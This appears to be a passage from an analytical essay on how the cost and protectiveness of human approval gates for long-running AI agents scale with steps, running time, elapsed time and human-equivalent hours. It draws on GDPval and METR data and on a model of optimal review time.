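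Hourly human review can become less protective when the model responds faster, because the agent takes more steps between reviews. Suppose a 400-step task takes 200 minutes, 60% of which is spent waiting for the model's output. If the model produces its output 2.5 times faster, the task takes 128 minutes, and the agent completes about 187 steps an hour instead of 120. If 1% of steps introduce an error, the chance of at least one error between reviews rises from 70% to 85%.

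Steps can also slow down during a task. Abhyankar and colleagues found that late steps could take three times as long as early ones, because the agents sent their whole history again at each step. If step time rises steadily from half a minute to 1.5 minutes at step 50 and keeps rising at the same rate, the first 50 steps take about 50 minutes and the first 100 take about 150, so doubling the number of steps triples the running time. Caching should reduce this effect.

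With a gate every 30 minutes, those 100 steps would fall into segments of about 35, 21, 17, 14 and 13 steps, so each review would cover fewer steps than the one before. That could help if errors are more common late in a task, but in many failed runs the first fault came early.

Spending shows a similar pattern. In Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0, the first, second and third hours of the runs accounted for 18%, 31% and 51% of the estimated cost. If cost grew with the square of elapsed time, the shares would be 11%, 33% and 56%. The match is fairly close, but the estimates assume no discount for cached text, and such a discount would make later steps cheaper. Some runs also finished early, which lowered spending in later hours.

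### How the unit changes the growth rate

Suppose the number of steps grows with human-equivalent hours H as

$$n = a H^{\alpha}$$

where a is the number of steps in a one-hour task. If a cost grows with the number of steps to the power p, then it grows with human hours to the power αp. A cost that is quadratic in steps is therefore linear in human hours when α is one half, and quadratic in both when α is 1. The table shows how much each cost rises when human hours double.

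| Growth in steps | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1.4 times | 2 times | 2.8 times |
| Power 1.5 | 1.7 times | 2.8 times | 4.8 times |
| Quadratic | 2 times | 4 times | 8 times |

This matters for deciding whether a gated agent saves any labour. Suppose the 100-step task in the earlier example, where the reviewer rereads some of the history at every gate, would take a person one hour.

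| Steps | Review labour | Human hours if α = 1 | Review per human hour | Human hours if α = 0.5 | Review per human hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22 min | 1 | 22 min | 1 | 22 min |
| 400 | 118 min | 4 | 30 min | 16 | 7 min |
| 1,600 | 952 min | 16 | 60 min | 256 | 4 min |

If α is 1, approving the agent's work takes longer than doing the job by hand once the task exceeds about 16 human hours. If α is 0.5, approval becomes a smaller share of the job as tasks get longer, even though the reviewer does the same work in both cases.

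It is reasonable to expect α to be below 1, because a person who writes a long program spends hours typing and looking things up, and an agent can do much of that in a few calls. But α = 0.5 probably couldn't hold over so wide a range of lengths. In the table, each step replaces 36 seconds of human work on the short task and almost ten minutes on the longest. An agent would have to do more in each call as tasks got longer, while more mistakes and repeated attempts would add steps.

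There seems to be no published curve of steps against human time. METR has most of the necessary data, since it has human times for its tasks and runs each agent six times on each task. However, it doesn't report how long the agents take, which it says varies greatly with the provider and the setup.

If the number of steps grows as human hours to the power α, a team could estimate α from its own records. If its one-hour tasks take 60 steps on average and its eight-hour tasks take 240, then α is ln 4 / ln 8, or about 0.67. A cost that grows with the square of the number of steps would then grow with human hours to the power 1.33.

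If the team leaves out failed runs, the remaining long tasks are probably the ones that suited the agent, so α comes out too low. Including them can also lower α if a limit on steps or time cuts off the longest runs. The effect could be large, since GPT-6 Astra cost an average of $664 on the Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks it didn't solve and $101 on those it did.

### Which measure predicts which cost

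| Measure | Costs it predicts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Agent steps | Gates triggered by actions, text sent to the model | How much each step does |
| Net change to the files | Time to read a diff | Actions outside the files |
| Running time | Chance of reaching a gate after working hours | How much there is to review |
| Elapsed time | Total delay, chance that an approval is out of date | How much of the delay is due to approval |
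| Human-equivalent hours | Value of the job, comparison between agents | Number of gates |

Steps are arguably the best single measure for planning gates. The harness can count them as the task runs, whereas nobody knows the final elapsed time or the net change until the task is over. The formula for the best gate spacing also uses an error rate per step. However, a team has to re-estimate that rate whenever it changes the model or the harness. Otherwise, an agent that starts combining ten commands in one script could do ten times as much work between gates under the same setting.

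Net change predicts reading time better if the reviewer reads a diff. In the earlier example, the diff grew by only half when the task doubled in length. But net change would be useless for an agent that mostly sends messages or buys supplies.

The argument for elapsed time is strongest when a job lasts for weeks but involves little activity. *ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks such as watching the news and warning of events that might move a prediction market. In one example, the agent is inactive for most of four simulated weeks. If it woke once a day and took five steps each time, it would take 140 steps. An hourly approval gate would stop it 672 times, usually with nothing new to review, while a gate every ten steps would stop it 14 times.

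For that agent, however, the delay at each gate matters more than the number of gates. A warning earns credit only if it comes before the market moves, so a twelve-hour wait for approval could make it worthless. Measuring the task in steps or human hours would not show this loss. The simulated clock also does not count the model's response time, which is reasonable over several weeks but would matter for an agent with only a few minutes to react.

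Human-equivalent hours are the best basis for comparing agents, because they don't change when an agent is slow or takes unnecessary steps. They can also be converted into a rough monetary value. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) does this by multiplying the time experts need for GDPval tasks by the median wage in their occupation. It records expert time with AI, expert time without AI, and the AI system's own completion time. Its main reference is expert time without AI, which doesn't depend on which model assists the expert.

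Its measure of expert time with AI includes waiting for the model as well as prompting, reviewing and correcting. That is reasonable if the expert watches the model work, but the developer in the invoice example does other work while the agent runs, so the measure would count some of the agent's running time as her labour.

Human hours are weak as a single measure because teams rarely know how long a job would take a person. They seldom time someone on it before giving it to an agent, and estimates become less reliable for very long jobs. METR (2026), in a January note on the limits of time horizons, points out that its tasks are self-contained, while most work that takes people months requires collaboration. The same project could take one person three months or three people one month.

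### Minutes of review per hour of human work

The simplest way to use human hours is to assume that review takes a fixed share of them. A first estimate of that share is 0.27, or about 16 minutes of review for each human hour, based on data from Patwardhan and colleagues. On the 220 tasks in GDPval's public subset, experts needed an average of 404 minutes to do the work and 109 minutes to review a model's version.

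Both times are approximate. The completion times are self-reported. Software recorded the review times, but in grading sessions where an expert compared unlabelled pieces of work, including one by a person. An approver would have only one piece to read and would probably already know the task, so 109 minutes may overstate how long approval takes. Approval could also take longer than that, because an approver is responsible for the mistakes she misses, while a grader only has to decide which piece is better.

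The result also depends on whether the mean or the median task time is used. The same paper's table of task characteristics gives a mean completion time of 9.49 hours and a median of 5 hours for this subset. Dividing the 109 minutes by those times gives ratios of 0.19 and 0.36, or about 11 and 22 minutes of review per human hour.

Averaging each task's ratio of review time to work time could give yet another answer. If a one-hour job takes 30 minutes to review and a 20-hour job takes two hours, the average ratio is 30%, but total review time is only 12% of total work time. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) shows that in METR's study of developers working with and without AI, the slowdown across the same 246 issues is 19% or 24%, depending on which average is used.

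The time an expert spends on review limits how much time an agent can save. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per GDPval task and expert review took 109, for a total of 113.5 minutes. Lijo calculates that this workflow can't be more than 3.6 times faster than an expert working alone, however good the model's output is. If the same work had four approval gates, each adding twelve minutes of waiting and two of resuming and deciding, the expert's labour would rise only from 109 to 117 minutes, but the maximum speed-up would fall from 3.6 to 2.4 times.

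The speed-up is smaller when some of the work fails review. Patwardhan and colleagues assume that the expert then does the whole job by hand. With M for the model's time, R for review, H for human time and w for the share of model outputs the expert accepts, the expected time is

$$M + R + (1-w)H$$

This is less than H only if w is greater than (M + R)/H. For GPT-5, the threshold is 28%, and experts preferred its work to the human version in 39% of cases, which gives an estimated speed-up of 1.12. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of its comparisons, so using it would have made the work slower. These estimates somewhat understate the benefit of using the models, because an expert might accept work that is only as good as the human version, or fix a small fault without starting again.

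Win rates were highest on tasks of up to two hours and declined steadily for longer ones. If review still took 0.27 times as long as doing the job by hand but the win rate fell to 20%, trying the agent first would take about 7% longer than doing the job by hand. The total time spent on review and rework can therefore grow faster than human hours, even if the review ratio stays constant.

It isn't clear that the ratio is constant either. GDPval's averages don't show whether a 20-hour task takes ten times as long to review as a two-hour one. In Lijo's model of a reviewer who balances her time against the harm from missed errors, the best checking time is

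$$V = \kappa \ln\left(\frac{qL}{\kappa}\right)$$

where κ is the average time it takes to find a defect that is there, q is the chance that the work has one, and L is the number of minutes saved by catching it. If qL is less than κ, she shouldn't check at all.

If doubling the length of a task doubles both κ and q but leaves L unchanged, the logarithm stays the same, so the best checking time grows in proportion to task length. With κ at 5 minutes, q at 5% and L at 590 minutes, she should check for about nine minutes, or about 18 on a task twice as long. But if a better agent cut q, the chance of a defect, to 0.5%, the best checking time would be zero, even though the task's length in human hours would be the same.

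Lijo tested part of the model on AI reviewers, which could look up any of nine figures in a financial brief. On average, they checked more when told that the error rate was higher, but in 96% of reviews they checked either nothing or everything. The experiment used a single AI model, so it is weak evidence of how people behave. The logarithm also depends on an assumption about how quickly reviewers find defects, and Lijo found that the logarithm does not hold under other plausible assumptions.

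A team could measure its own ratio by timing reviews of short and long tasks for which it has decent estimates of human time. It would need to keep separate results for each agent, because a ratio measured on a less reliable agent would probably overstate how much review a more reliable one needs.
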